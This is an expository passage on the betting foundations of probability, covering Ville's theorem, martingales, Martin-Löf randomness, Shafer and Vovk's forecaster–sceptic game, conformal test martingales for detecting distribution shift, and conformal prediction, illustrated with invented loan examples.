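Von Mises's selection rules test only whether the long-run frequency stays the same. Jean Ville, a French mathematician, proved in his 1939 thesis that a sequence can pass every such test and yet behave in a way that coin tosses don't. For any countable set of selection rules, there is a sequence of 1s and 0s in which the frequency of 1s tends to 1/2, both overall and in every infinite subsequence that the rules pick. But the running frequency of 1s never falls below 1/2, so if 1 stands for heads, tails are never ahead.

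### How the sequence gets past the rules

Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen point out in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness* (2009) that Wald's own proof that collectives exist produces a sequence of this kind. Suppose there are only two rules, "pick every place" and "pick every place after a 1". Wald's method groups the places by which rules would pick them, and fills each group with 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

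Only "every place" picks the first place, because nothing comes before it. It is the first in its group, so it gets a 1. The second place follows a 1, so both rules pick it. It is the first in its group and also gets a 1. The third place also follows a 1, so it is the second in that group and gets a 0. The fourth follows a 0, so only "every place" picks it. It is the second in that group and gets a 0. The result is 11001100..., in which half of all digits are 1s and half of the digits after a 1 are 1s. Each group starts with a 1 and then alternates, so the 0s never outnumber the 1s at any point in the sequence.

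The sequence 11001100... clearly does not look like coin tosses, and a third rule, "pick every fourth place", would detect the pattern. But the method can handle that rule too, and then any others, as long as it adds them slowly enough. *Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Jean Ville* (Lieb, Osherson and Weinstein, 2018) gives a short proof for the full countable case, with the roles of 0 and 1 exchanged.

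With a fair coin, the probability that tails are never ahead is about 8% over 100 tosses, 0.08% over a million, and zero if the tossing never ends. Tails are never ahead in Ville's sequence, so it violates the *law of the iterated logarithm*. According to this law, with probability one, the number of heads in $n$ tosses keeps straying from $n/2$ in both directions, by distances close to $\sqrt{(n \ln \ln n)/2}$. For a million tosses, that is about 1,150 heads.

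### How a gambler can exploit it

*Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (Bienvenu and Shen, 2009) describes how to make money from such a sequence by betting at even odds. The lead, defined as the number of heads minus the number of tails, is never negative, which leaves two possibilities.

If the lead grows without limit, the gambler stakes the same small sum on heads every time. Her profit is that sum times the lead, so she never goes into debt and her profit grows without limit. Otherwise, the lead eventually stops dropping below some value, such as zero, but keeps returning to it. Each time it returns, the next toss has to be heads, so she can stake everything on it. She doesn't know in advance which case applies, what the lowest value is, or when the lead will stop dropping below it. But there are countably many combinations, so she can divide her money among accounts, one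 for each combination. At least one account will grow without limit.

Selection rules miss this because they measure profit *per bet*. Using a selection rule is like staking 1 on each chosen toss, with unlimited credit, and the rule shows that a sequence is not random only if the average profit per bet does not tend to zero. A lead of 1,000 after a million tosses is a profit of 0.001 per bet, which is compatible with a limit of zero. Ville instead considered the gambler's total profit. He also ruled out debt and let her vary her stakes, so she could reinvest her winnings.

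Von Mises accepted the theorem but saw no reason to change his theory. At a conference in Geneva in 1937, Wald protested that critics who had accused the theory of excluding some sequences were now accusing it of not excluding enough. Von Mises and Wald had a point, since a bank that wants to know its default rate has little use for the law of the iterated logarithm. But the bank does need to know how far the rate might stray in 2,000 loans. A theory about the limits of infinite sequences doesn't directly provide that, whereas a gambler's capital is a definite number after any finite record.

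### Martingales and Ville's inequality

A *betting strategy* decides how much to stake on the next outcome, and on which side, using only what has happened so far. Ville's gambler starts with a capital of 1 and never stakes more than she has. Let $m(x)$ be her capital after a string of outcomes $x$, and write $x1$ and $x0$ for the same string followed by a 1 or a 0. At even odds, what she would win on one side equals what she would lose on the other, so

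$$m(x) = \frac{m(x1) + m(x0)}{2}.$$

Ville called any function with this property a *martingale*. Gamblers had long used the word for doubling one's stake after every loss. If the odds correspond to a probability $p$ of heads, the condition becomes $m(x) = p\,m(x1) + (1-p)\,m(x0)$.

Suppose the gambler stakes 20% of her capital on heads at every toss, at even odds. Heads multiplies her capital by 1.2 and tails by 0.8, so after $h$ heads and $t$ tails, in any order, she has $1.2^h \times 0.8^t$ times her starting capital. After 100 tosses, she has about 7.5 times her starting capital if 60 were heads and about 430 times if 70 were. With 50 heads, she loses most of her money.

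*Ville's inequality* limits how often this can happen if the odds are right. For a gambler who starts with 1 and can't go into debt,

$$\Pr(\text{her capital ever reaches } C) \le \frac{1}{C}.$$

To prove it, let her stop betting as soon as she reaches $C$. Every bet is fair, so her expected capital after any number of tosses is still 1. If she had reached $C$ by then with probability greater than $1/C$, those cases alone would bring her expected capital above 1.

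| Heads in 100 tosses | Final capital | Ville's limit on the probability of ever having this much | Probability of at least this many heads in 100 fair tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.13 | no limit | 54% |
| 55 | 0.99 | no limit | 18% |
| 60 | 7.5 | 13% | 2.8% |
| 70 | 430 | 0.23% | 0.004% |

A capital of 7.5 is weak evidence against a fair coin, and 430 is strong evidence. Ville's limits are higher than the exact probabilities in the last column partly because they hold throughout the game. The gambler may check her capital after each toss and stop when she likes, whereas the exact probabilities are valid only if she decided beforehand to count the heads after exactly 100 tosses.

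The factors 1.2 and 0.8 are 0.6/0.5 and 0.4/0.5, so her capital is the probability of the observed tosses for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, divided by their probability for a fair coin. Bienvenu and Shen explain that every martingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative is a ratio of this kind. A gambler therefore always bets on some alternative to the official odds. This one bets on 60% heads, so she loses money when the coin gives 50 heads.

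Conversely, for any event of small probability $\varepsilon$, there is a strategy that turns 1 into $1/\varepsilon$ if the event happens. The gambler bets so that her capital always equals the event's current probability divided by $\varepsilon$. If she bets on getting at least 70 heads in 100 tosses, she can multiply her money by about 25,000 when that happens, but she loses everything otherwise.

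This gives Cournot's principle a new form, in which a gambler who chooses a strategy in advance and never risks bankruptcy will not multiply their capital by a large factor. The older form rules out events of very small probability. Shafer (2007) credits Ville with proving in 1939 that the two forms are equivalent when the gambler can buy any bet at its expected value.

Betting also makes it easier to account for a search through many patterns. A gambler who doesn't know which pattern to expect can divide her starting capital equally among a billion simple ones. In the elections whose digits matched $\pi$, the share she staked on $\pi$ would have grown by a factor of $10^{15}$, leaving her with a million times her starting capital.

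### Martin-Löf's definition

In 1966 Per Martin-Löf proposed that a random sequence is one that obeys every law of probability, meaning every property that holds with probability one. A random sequence must therefore have no property of probability zero. But each individual infinite sequence of fair coin tosses has probability zero, so the definition, taken literally, would exclude every sequence.

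Martin-Löf's solution was to count a property only if an algorithm, given any $\varepsilon > 0$, can list finite strings with total probability at most $\varepsilon$ such that every sequence with the property begins with one of them. For the sequence 010101..., it can list the single string of the first $k$ digits, which has probability $2^{-k}$. For "tails are never ahead", it can list all strings of some large length in which tails are never ahead. Martin-Löf's definition therefore excludes Ville's sequence. There are only countably many algorithms, so the sequences they exclude have total probability zero, and almost all sequences are random.

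Around 1970 Claus-Peter Schnorr proved that a sequence is random in Martin-Löf's sense exactly when no betting strategy from a certain class can make unlimited money on it. The class contains the strategies whose capital an algorithm can approximate from below, even if the error cannot be computed. Schnorr found this condition unnatural and preferred strategies whose capital an algorithm can compute to any precision. None of these can make unlimited money on certain sequences that are not random in Martin-Löf's sense, so the meaning of "random" still depends on which strategies are allowed.

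*Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) proves that every Martin-Löf random sequence of coin tosses has limiting frequency 1/2 and passes Church's test with all computable selection rules. In that sense, Martin-Löf's definition does what von Mises wanted and also answers Ville's objection.

This definition still requires a distribution, because the total probability of a list of strings depends on which probabilities one uses. A sequence with 90% heads may be random relative to a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9, but it is not random relative to a fair coin. *Typical = random* (2023) therefore uses the term "$P$-random", where $P$ is the distribution, and discusses an old question from von Mises and Kolmogorov, whether probability or randomness comes first. In Martin-Löf's definition, probability comes first, since a sequence is random only relative to a given distribution.

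Like von Mises's conditions, the definition concerns infinite sequences, so no finite record can show whether data meet it. Kolmogorov's related theory covers finite sequences, but its results hold only up to an unspecified constant. Vovk warns that a constant of 100 in the measure of complexity means a factor of $2^{100}$ in the corresponding significance level, which makes the result useless for statistics.

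### A forecaster and a sceptic

Vladimir Vovk, a former student of Kolmogorov, argued in *A logic of probability, with application to the foundations of statistics* (1993) that people should give up looking for a general empirical theory of probability and be content with a logic that relates probabilistic theories to observations. He based this logic on a version of Ville's principle that no gambling strategy will succeed.

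Vovk and Glenn Shafer developed this into a full theory in their 2001 book, *Probability and Finance*. Its basic game has a forecaster and a sceptic. In each round:

1. The forecaster states a probability $p$ that something will happen.
2. The sceptic chooses a stake $M$.
3. The outcome $y$ appears, 1 if the thing happens and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The sceptic's capital changes by $M(y - p)$.

The stake $M$ is the number of tickets the sceptic buys. Each ticket costs $p$ and pays 1 if the event happens. If a loan has a forecast 8% chance of default, 10 tickets cost 0.80. The sceptic gains 9.20 if the borrower defaults and loses 0.80 otherwise. A negative $M$ means selling tickets, which is a bet that the borrower will repay.

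The sceptic is an imaginary player, so no money needs to change hands. We can use this player to interpret the forecasts as meaning that nobody who bets at these prices without risking bankruptcy will get very rich. If a rule, a computer program or a rival expert multiplies its imaginary capital by a large factor by betting this way, that is evidence against the forecasts.

### The law of large numbers without independence

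In the chapter *The Bounded Strong Law of Large Numbers*, Shafer and Vovk (2001) prove that the sceptic has a strategy that never puts her in debt and makes her capital grow to infinity unless the average difference between outcomes and forecasts tends to zero.

Write $d_i = y_i - p_i$ for the difference in round $i$, which is always between −1 and 1. The sceptic chooses a fraction $\varepsilon$ of at most 1/2 and in every round buys $\varepsilon$ tickets for each unit of capital she has. Starting from 1, her capital after $n$ rounds is

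$$K_n = (1 + \varepsilon d_1)(1 + \varepsilon d_2) \cdots (1 + \varepsilon d_n).$$

None of these factors is negative, so she can't go bankrupt. Suppose her capital never exceeds some number $C$. Then the sum of the logarithms of the factors never exceeds $\ln C$. For any $t \ge -1/2$, $\ln(1+t)$ is at least $t - t^2$, and $d_i^2$ is at most 1, so

$$\varepsilon(d_1 + \cdots + d_n) - \varepsilon^2 n \le \ln C.$$

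Dividing by $\varepsilon n$ gives

$$\frac{d_1 + \cdots + d_n}{n} \le \varepsilon + \frac{\ln C}{\varepsilon n}.$$

The last term shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so if the sceptic's capital is bounded, outcomes can't keep exceeding forecasts by more than $\varepsilon$ on average.

She doesn't have to choose a single $\varepsilon$. She divides her starting capital among accounts with fractions 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and a matching set of accounts that sell tickets instead of buying them. If the average difference does not tend to zero, the capital in at least one account grows without bound. She sets some of the money aside each time an account reaches a new target, so her total capital then tends to infinity.

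Hoeffding's proof needed independence to turn the expected value of a product into a product of expected values. Here the product is the sceptic's actual capital on the one sequence that occurs, so the proof takes no expected value and needs neither independence nor a distribution over sequences. The result holds even if an opponent chooses each outcome after seeing the sceptic's stake.

People who prefer to assume a joint distribution can still derive the classical law by taking each forecast to be the probability of the next outcome given the earlier ones. Dawid and Vovk (1999) emphasise that a result proved in this way holds for any underlying distribution.

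The betting game gives the same margin of 3 percentage points as the bank's calculation. A loan has only two outcomes, so the sceptic can build any payoff from cash and tickets. At forecast $p$, a payoff of $e^{\lambda(y-p)}$ costs at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$, by the same bound as in Hoeffding's proof. She can therefore multiply her capital by at least $e^{\lambda(y-p) - \lambda^2/8}$ on each loan. Suppose she bets half her money on too many defaults, with $\lambda$ about 0.12, and half on too few, with $\lambda$ about $-0.12$. If the default rate over 2,000 loans differs from the average forecast by the bank's margin or more, she ends up with at least 20 times her starting capital. By Ville's inequality, a factor of 20 corresponds to the 5% in the bank's original calculation.

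However, this margin concerns the gap between the bank's forecasts and the outcomes on the same loans, so it does not measure the error rate on future loans.

### Where the dependence goes

The model discussed earlier makes errors on 5.3% of loans in good years and 10.7% in bad ones, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. Before the year begins, 8% is the right probability of an error on any loan in it. But the sceptic can profit from a forecaster who repeats 8% for all 2,000 loans. She uses half her capital to bet as if the rate were 5.3% and the other half as if it were 10.7%. If the year brings either 106 or 214 errors, she multiplies her money by more than 4,000.

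She succeeds because the forecaster ignored the evidence from the early loans about which kind of year it was. A forecaster who starts by weighting the two kinds of year equally and then updates the weights would also begin at 8%, but would forecast about 10.6% after 21 errors in 200 loans. The loans are still as dependent as before. The betting approach works without assuming independence, provided someone produces forecasts that account for the dependence, as these do.

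Valery Tutubalin of Moscow University misunderstood this point in an otherwise admiring review of the book. He wrote that nothing guarantees that the differences between outcomes and forecasts are independent, so he recommended checking a weather forecaster's record separately for Mondays, Tuesdays and so on. Shafer and Vovk (2002), in *On a Review by V. N. Tutubalin*, replied that they don't assume independence in any sense, and that they recommend such checks too. The sceptic may use anything she knows when she places a bet, including the day of the week. If she bets only on Mondays, the law of large numbers applies to Mondays. Von Mises's selection rules are therefore a special case of betting strategies, in which the sceptic decides only when to bet.

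Tutubalin also asked who could bet on measurement errors, since nobody knows the true value and the bets could never be settled. Shafer and Vovk conceded that no real person could, but answered that the sceptic is a theoretical player who may know things the scientists don't. Imagining such a player is a reasonable way to state what it means for measurements to be unbiased, but a bet that nobody can settle can't test whether they are. Bets on the bank's loans can be settled, because the bank eventually learns whether each borrower defaulted.

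### What has to come with the data

Derr and Williamson describe von Mises's theory as one that "starts with data". This is only partly true of Vovk's. His approach needs no distribution behind the data and is applied to the outcomes that actually occurred, but it also needs forecasts and a set of allowed strategies. Under this approach, a list of 10,000 loans with 1,000 defaults is not enough to determine whether the list is random. Betting on the same list, a sceptic might get rich against one set of forecasts but have no allowed strategy that succeeds against another.

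The choice of strategies matters just as much. Shafer and Vovk allow a forecaster to make a modest claim, for example that nobody can beat the forecasts using only information from the US National Weather Service. A bank might claim that its default forecasts are hard to beat for anyone who has seen only the loan applications. An investigator who knows which borrowers have just lost their jobs could probably beat its forecasts easily without refuting that claim.

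Forecasts can come from many places, such as a theory in physics or a market in finance. Shafer and Vovk give the example of the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if the Democratic candidate wins the US presidential election. If such elections continued forever, either the average price would approach the frequency of Democratic wins, or a trader could become infinitely rich while risking only a dollar. Shafer and Vovk admit that this ignores trading costs, among other things. The argument doesn't require presidential elections to be independent draws from a fixed distribution, which they hardly are.

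### Has the assumption only moved?

A critic could say that the forecasts simply replace the unknown distribution. Someone who forecasts 8% for every loan makes much the same assumption as before. Also, a finite record cannot prove that a sceptic will never get rich.

A forecaster's probabilities are still an assumption, but a much smaller one than a joint distribution, and easier to examine. A joint distribution for 2,000 yes-or-no outcomes assigns probabilities to all $2^{2000}$ possible histories, only one of which will happen. A forecaster states 2,000 numbers, one for each loan as it comes up. We can record each forecast beforehand and compare it with the outcome, but no one has ever observed a data-generating distribution.

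In *Logic of subjective probability*, Vovk (2023) argues that well-tested forecasts acquire some features of objective probabilities. He relies on Jeffreys's law, the result that two successful forecasters must issue similar forecasts. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) proves a version of this law for long-term predictions by constructing a strategy that discredits at least one of two forecasters who disagree.

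For example, one forecaster gives every loan a 5% chance of default and another gives every loan 15%. A sceptic opens an account against each of them and bets in both as if the chance were 8.8%. If a borrower defaults, the first account is multiplied by 1.76 and the second by 0.59. If the borrower repays, the factors are 0.96 and 1.07. In both cases the product of the two accounts grows by 3%. After 500 loans the product is about 3 million times its starting value, so at least one account has grown more than 1,700-fold, whatever the borrowers did. This discredits at least one forecaster without assuming that a true probability of default exists.

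This reply works only if the sceptic sees both sets of forecasts. If one lender claims only that its forecasts are hard to beat for people who know the borrower's income, and another uses a full credit history, their forecasts can differ widely even though both claims hold. Withstanding a particular sceptic may also be weak evidence of the forecaster's knowledge, because a forecaster who knows the sceptic's strategy can choose forecasts to defeat it.

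A good record also does not guarantee good future forecasts. But a bank can let the sceptic keep betting, and if lending conditions change, the bank may notice from her growing capital long before the year is over.

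## Testing a data set for departures from independent sampling

A sceptic can bet against the assumption that a list of loans is exchangeable even when nobody has stated any odds, because the assumption itself fixes some. The sceptic gives each loan a score for how strange it looks. If every order of the loans is equally probable, the latest loan's score is equally likely to have any rank among the scores so far. This is true for every data-generating distribution, so the sceptic can bet on the ranks without knowing which distribution is right. According to *Testing Randomness Online* (Vovk, 2021), all the methods then known for testing the i.i.d. assumption as data arrive worked this way.

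### From scores to capital

The method is known as a *conformal test martingale*, and it repeats four steps for each new data point.

1. Score every point seen so far for strangeness. The score can come from almost any machine-learning algorithm and may compare each point with all the others, but it must not depend on their order.
2. Turn the rank of the newest score into a number between 0 and 1, called a *p-value*. A low p-value means that the newest point is stranger than most.
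3. Bet on where the p-value will fall. The bet is a function $f$ that gives a multiplier for every possible p-value, and the multipliers must average 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. The sceptic chooses $f$ before seeing the new point.
4. Multiply the capital by $f(p_n)$.

If $\alpha_i$ is the score of point $i$, the p-value of point $n$ is

$$p_n = \frac{\#\{i : \alpha_i > \alpha_n\} + \theta_n \times \#\{i : \alpha_i = \alpha_n\}}{n},$$

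where $i$ runs from 1 to $n$ and $\theta_n$ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. The random number breaks ties and spreads the p-value evenly over the interval.

Under exchangeability the p-values are uniform and independent. Suppose we know which six scores occurred but not their order. Each is equally likely to have come last, so the rank of the sixth score is uniform. If we set that score aside, every order of the other five is still equally likely, so the rank of the fifth score among those five is also uniform, whatever the sixth score's rank was. The sceptic's bets are therefore fair, and by Ville's inequality the probability that her capital ever reaches $C$ times its starting value is at most $1/C$.

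Here are six invented loans. Each loan's score is the distance between the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment) and the default probability the bank's model predicted. A loan with a predicted probability of 10% scores 0.10 if the borrower repays and 0.90 if the borrower defaults. The sceptic uses $f(p) = 1/(2\sqrt{p})$, and so gains when the p-value is below 1/4 and loses when it is above.

| Loan | Score | Random number | p-value | Multiplier | Capital |
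|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 1.12 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 1.29 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.58 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 2.24 | 2.02 |

When loan 3 arrives, one score is higher than its own (loan 2) and two are equal to it (loan 1 and loan 3 itself), so its p-value is $(1 + 0.7 \times 2)/3 = 0.80$. Each of the last three loans has a higher strangeness score than all the loans before it, and the capital ends at about 2. This is weak evidence against independent sampling, because by Ville's inequality the capital could reach 2 with probability up to one half even if the loans were independent samples from one distribution. If the next four loans also had record scores, with random numbers of 0.5, the capital would rise to about 36.

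The sceptic in this test may look only at earlier p-values, whereas the sceptic in Shafer and Vovk's game may use anything she knows. Suppose loan 1 had scored 0.90, which is rare for this model. Anyone who knew this score could bet that loan 2 would rank lower, and would usually win even if the loans were i.i.d. Vovk points out that for someone who sees the observations, no bet worth making is fair under every exchangeable distribution.

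### Postal digits and absent couriers

Vovk's main example is a set of 9,298 handwritten digits from the US Postal Service (USPS), each an image of 16 by 16 pixels with a label from 0 to 9. He scores each image by dividing its distance to the nearest other image with the same label by its distance to the nearest image with a different label. A 4 that is closer to a 9 than to any other 4 gets a high score.

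A sceptic who bet against independent sampling, taking the digits in their original order, turned a capital of 1 into $4.71 \times 10^{18}$. When Vovk shuffled the digits and ran the same strategy, the capital ended at 0.0142. The order of the digits therefore matters, and Vovk judges that it would definitely have been desirable to retrain a classifier after about the 2,400th digit.

The winning strategy was complicated because it could change its bets over time and sit out some digits. A simpler strategy, whose result is easier to interpret, reached $2.18 \times 10^{10}$. It spreads the starting capital over all the functions $f(p) = \kappa p^{\kappa-1}$ with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 (the loan example uses $\kappa = 1/2$). These bets gain only from low p-values, so new digits must have looked strange, compared with the ones before them, far more often than expected under exchangeability.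 The cause can't be identified from the capital alone. It might be new writers or a different way of collecting the images.

Vovk also applied a conventional test, Bartels's ratio test, to the strangeness scores for the whole file at once. It checks whether neighboring values are more alike than chance would make them, and it gave a p-value of $2.7 \times 10^{-11}$. He doesn't find this particularly useful. The test needs all 9,298 digits, so its result comes too late to retrain at the 2,400th.

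His other data set records 740 absences from work at a Brazilian courier company between 2007 and 2010. He scored each one on the employee's age, education, number of children and disciplinary record. The p-values tended to be too high, so later absences looked more ordinary than they should have. A sceptic who bets only on low p-values would miss this. The sceptic in the loan example would likewise miss a model that improves. If the same six loans arrive in reverse order, with the same random numbers, her capital falls to 0.04.

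Vovk credits Fedorova and Nouretdinov with the idea of a bet that gains from unevenness in the p-values in any direction. He divided the interval from 0 to 1 into ten bins, put ten dummy p-values into each, and made each bin's multiplier grow with the number of p-values that had already landed there. For example, if 15 of the first 100 p-values are in the top bin, the next one to land there multiplies the capital by $(10+15)/(10+10) = 1.25$. The final capital was 100.50, against 0.00841 when the same absences were shuffled.

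By the statistician Harold Jeffreys's rule of thumb, anything above 100 is decisive. Vovk describes his result as bordering on the category below that. A version with two more attributes, more bins and a slightly different score reached 3,446.75. However, Ville's inequality applies only to a strategy chosen in advance, not to the best of several, though it would apply to the average of several strategies' capitals. None of the versions detected anything before the 650th absence, so a manager watching for a change would have waited most of the three years.

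### Watching a model after release

A bank can run the same test on a model already in use, but it often has to do so without outcomes, because a borrower may take years to default. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) therefore monitor a score that needs only the input, such as how uncertain a classifier is about each new image. They identify two difficulties.

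One problem is contamination. If the new cases after a change are all strange in the same way, they soon make up a large part of the record, and the next strange case looks normal beside them. The remedy is to compare every new case with a fixed reference set from before the change, but then the ranks are no longer independent. With a reference set of one loan, the first new score has a probability of 1/2 of being higher than the reference score. If it is, the next one has a probability of 2/3, because the reference loan is now more likely to be a low one. A sceptic who kept betting at the old odds could therefore win a lot of money even if the loans had not changed.

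Developers deal with this in different ways. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) calculates the exact probability of each rank given all earlier ranks, like the 2/3 in the example, and uses those probabilities as the odds. Liu and colleagues charge the sceptic a fee on every bet, large enough to cover the possible error in the reference set. With 2,000 reference cases and 95% confidence, a standard fee corresponds to 0.03 on the scale of p-values, so a change that moves the average p-value from 0.50 to 0.52 would go unnoticed. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies a conformal martingale with one frozen reference set to safety classifiers. It doesn't prove that the bets stay fair, and it checks the false-alarm rate only by experiment, over the periods it tested. Those checks may be enough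 in practice, but they don't guarantee the false-alarm rate of a monitor that runs indefinitely.

The other difficulty is a late change, because the sceptic loses money as long as nothing is wrong. With Vovk's shuffled digits, she would have had to multiply her capital by 70 just to get back to 1. Liu and colleagues divide the starting capital among accounts that begin betting at different times and hold cash until then. The account that starts just after a change has lost nothing, but it is small. If the change comes after 4,000 cases, its share is somewhat less than 1/4,000, so it must grow at least 80,000-fold before the total reaches 20. At 10% growth per case, that takes about 120 cases, compared with about 30 for a sceptic who knew when to start. They prove that any method that keeps the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm below a fixed level must have some delay of this kind,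 which grows with the logarithm of the number of cases before the change.

Their experiments used simulated data and ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage. When the change came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal cases, the method detected it two to five times faster than earlier methods did. The damage in ImageNet-C is artificial and begins abruptly, whereas a bank's customers may change slowly.

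An older approach accepts occasional false alarms. The CUSUM procedure, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, raises an alarm when the capital has grown by a factor $c$ from its lowest point since the last alarm, so earlier losses don't matter. Kolmogorov and his student Albert Shiryaev settled on a procedure of this type around 1959. Vovk proves that with a conformal martingale, the average wait for a false alarm is at least $c$ observations. A bank that makes 10,000 loans a year and sets $c$ to 10,000 would therefore wait at least a year, on average, for a false alarm. Because i.i.d. data will eventually set off the procedure, an alarm is a reason to investigate but isn't, by itself, strong evidence that the data aren't i.i.d.

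A monitor can also raise an alarm because of how it was built. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) warns that scores based on a model's forecast errors can be dependent because the errors are, and that overlapping forecasts and a model that keeps adapting can make this worse. Suppose that every month a bank forecasts total defaults over the next twelve months. Successive forecasts share eleven months, so one bad month affects twelve scores in a row. The monitor's capital may then grow even though lending conditions are no less stable than before.

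### What the test can miss

A low capital is not evidence for the i.i.d. assumption. Jeffreys's rule is misleading here because it counts any value below 1 as support for the hypothesis under test. The six loans in reverse order have almost steadily falling scores, but the capital was 0.04 because the sceptic had bet on the wrong pattern.

The score matters just as much. If every loan gets the same score, the p-values are the random numbers $\theta_n$, and no bet can detect a departure from the assumption. A score based on the model's errors won't detect a change in borrowers' ages that leaves the errors unchanged. Abraham Wald's 1943 test for choosing between two fully specified distributions needs the fewest observations on average for given error rates. Vovk thinks looking for such a result here would be too ambitious, because there are endless ways to depart from the assumption and designing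 a good score can require intelligence.

No score can detect certain departures from independent sampling. Suppose a developer shuffles a file of loans once and then gives every user the same file in the same order. The delivery is therefore not random, but a user who reads the file once sees an order that a fresh shuffle could equally well have produced. The repetition shows only when the file starts again from the beginning. Similarly, loans from a single good year look exactly like i.i.d. data within that year.

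Shuffling also destroys most of the evidence that the test uses. The digit images Vovk tested failed by a wide margin in their original order but passed after he shuffled them. Testing a data set therefore requires its original order, or at least the dates of its examples, and many published data sets include neither.

### When exchangeable data are not i.i.d.

A conformal martingale tests exchangeability, which is a weaker assumption than independent sampling from a single distribution. Because of de Finetti's theorem, the distinction makes no difference to the test for data that could continue indefinitely, but it can make a very large difference for a fixed number of data points.

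Drawing both balls without replacement from an urn with one red and one black ball gives red-black or black-red, each with probability 1/2. The draws are therefore exchangeable, and they always produce one ball of each color. If they were i.i.d. with probability $q$ of red, the probability of one of each would be $2q(1-q)$, which is at most 1/2. Averaging over values of $q$ can't raise it above 1/2, so no mixture of i.i.d. draws has the same distribution as the draws from this urn.

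Vovk notes that 1,000 coin tosses have at most a 2.52% probability of giving exactly 500 heads if they are i.i.d., whatever the coin's bias, but can be certain to do so if they are only exchangeable. This matters in machine learning because developers often build test sets with equal numbers of each label. A shuffled set with exactly 500 defaults and 500 repaid loans is exchangeable, so no conformal martingale will flag it, even though the even split is evidence that someone arranged it.

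The gap is much wider when each data point can take many values. Suppose someone names seven values in advance, and the data then consist of those seven in some order. Exchangeability allows this with probability 1. Under the i.i.d. assumption, the best case is that all seven values are equally probable, and the probability is

$$\frac{7!}{7^7} \approx 0.6\%.$$

With 18 values the probability is below 1 in 3 million, roughly the standard for a discovery in particle physics. Vovk proves that no example can be more extreme. For $N$ data points, the largest probability of an event under exchangeability is at most $N^N/N!$ times its largest probability under the i.i.d. assumption. That factor grows exponentially with $N$, whereas for yes-or-no data the largest factor grows only like the square root of $N$. A bank can't reject the i.i.d. assumption merely because no two of its loans are identical,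 since it didn't specify those loans beforehand.

The test has to be about exchangeability because scores computed from i.i.d. data can be exchangeable without being i.i.d. Suppose the bank scores a loan 1 if its amount is at or above the median of all the others, and 0 otherwise. If 1,000 loans are i.i.d. and all have different amounts, exactly 500 will score 1. This fixed total makes the scores dependent, so a test designed only for i.i.d. data could wrongly reject the loans.

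### What prediction gains from the stronger assumption

The uniform rank is also the basis of *conformal prediction*, which gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. Suppose a bank predicts how much it will recover from each defaulted loan, and has 99 past cases that it didn't use to build the predictor. If these and the next case are exchangeable, the size of the next error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. With probability at least 95%, the next error is not one of the five largest, so it is no bigger than the 95th smallest of the past errors. If that past error is \$1,200 and the bank predicts a recovery of \$5,000, its 95% interval runs from \$3,800 to \$6,200.

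*Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) describes the general method as a use of testing. The method pairs the new case with each possible answer in turn, adds the pair to the data, and keeps the answers for which a test doesn't reject the assumption of independent sampling. A 95% interval is right 95% of the time on average over all cases, but not necessarily for a particular group, such as large loans.

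With 99 past cases, the smallest p-value that any answer can get is 1/100. A bank that wants 99.5% confidence can't exclude any answer at all. Vovk (2025), in *Inductive randomness predictors*, shows that the i.i.d. assumption allows somewhat more. Suppose the bank fixed a limit for the error beforehand, and none of the 99 past errors exceeded it. Under exchangeability, the p-value for an error above the limit is 1/100, because one exception among 100 cases is equally likely to be in any position. If the cases are i.i.d., each with probability $q$ of exceeding the limit, the probability of 99 errors within the limit followed by one above it is

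$$q(1-q)^{99} \le \frac{1}{100}\left(\frac{99}{100}\right)^{99} \approx 0.0037.$$

The improvement is a factor of about $e \approx 2.72$, because i.i.d. data produce exactly one exception in 100 cases at most 37% of the time. If three past errors had exceeded the limit, the p-value would be about 2% instead of 4%.

Vovk proves that every conformal predictor of this kind, with cases set aside for calibration, could be improved in this way. But the published version of *Inductive randomness predictors* doesn't suggest replacing conformal predictors, because the improved predictors are more complicated and harder to compute, and a gain of the full factor is rare.

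More general results also limit the gain. Vovk (2025), in *Set and functional prediction*, measures how much capital a sceptic makes by betting against each wrong answer. Moving from the i.i.d. assumption to exchangeability reduces this capital by a factor whose average is at most $e$, and $e$ is the smallest constant for which this bound holds. Vovk (2026), in *Universality of conformal prediction under the assumption of randomness*, concludes that only limited gains in efficiency are possible.

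This is surprising, because the gap between the two assumptions grows exponentially. The seven values help explain why it happens. Suppose the first six data points were all different. Someone who assumes i.i.d. data could use the 0.6% to predict with great confidence that the seventh won't be the missing value. But if the values are equally probable, six different ones in a row already have a probability of only 4.3%, and the seventh then has a 1 in 7 chance of completing the set. Most of the apparent confidence comes from the first six points, which already look odd for i.i.d. data. Vovk similarly explains that the gap matters for prediction only when the data are untypical of i.i.d. data.

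### Whether exchangeability is a better assumption

Vovk shows that any predictor with a guaranteed confidence level for i.i.d. data can be converted into a conformal predictor without losing much efficiency. So a bank that wants prediction intervals loses little efficiency by assuming only exchangeability, which is weaker than the i.i.d. assumption and can be tested on the data.

Höltgen and Williamson mention in a footnote that conformal prediction doesn't assume a data-generating distribution, but they add that its reliance on exchangeability exposes it to similar criticism. They are right when the next case lies in the future, because "every order of these 100 loans is equally probable" is still a claim about probabilities, and nobody shuffled this year's loans together with next year's. The criticism is weaker when somebody shuffled the cases or picked them by lottery, because equal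 probability then describes a physical procedure. A monitor can also detect failures of exchangeability while the model is in use, but only for the patterns that its score and bets cover.

### After a rejection

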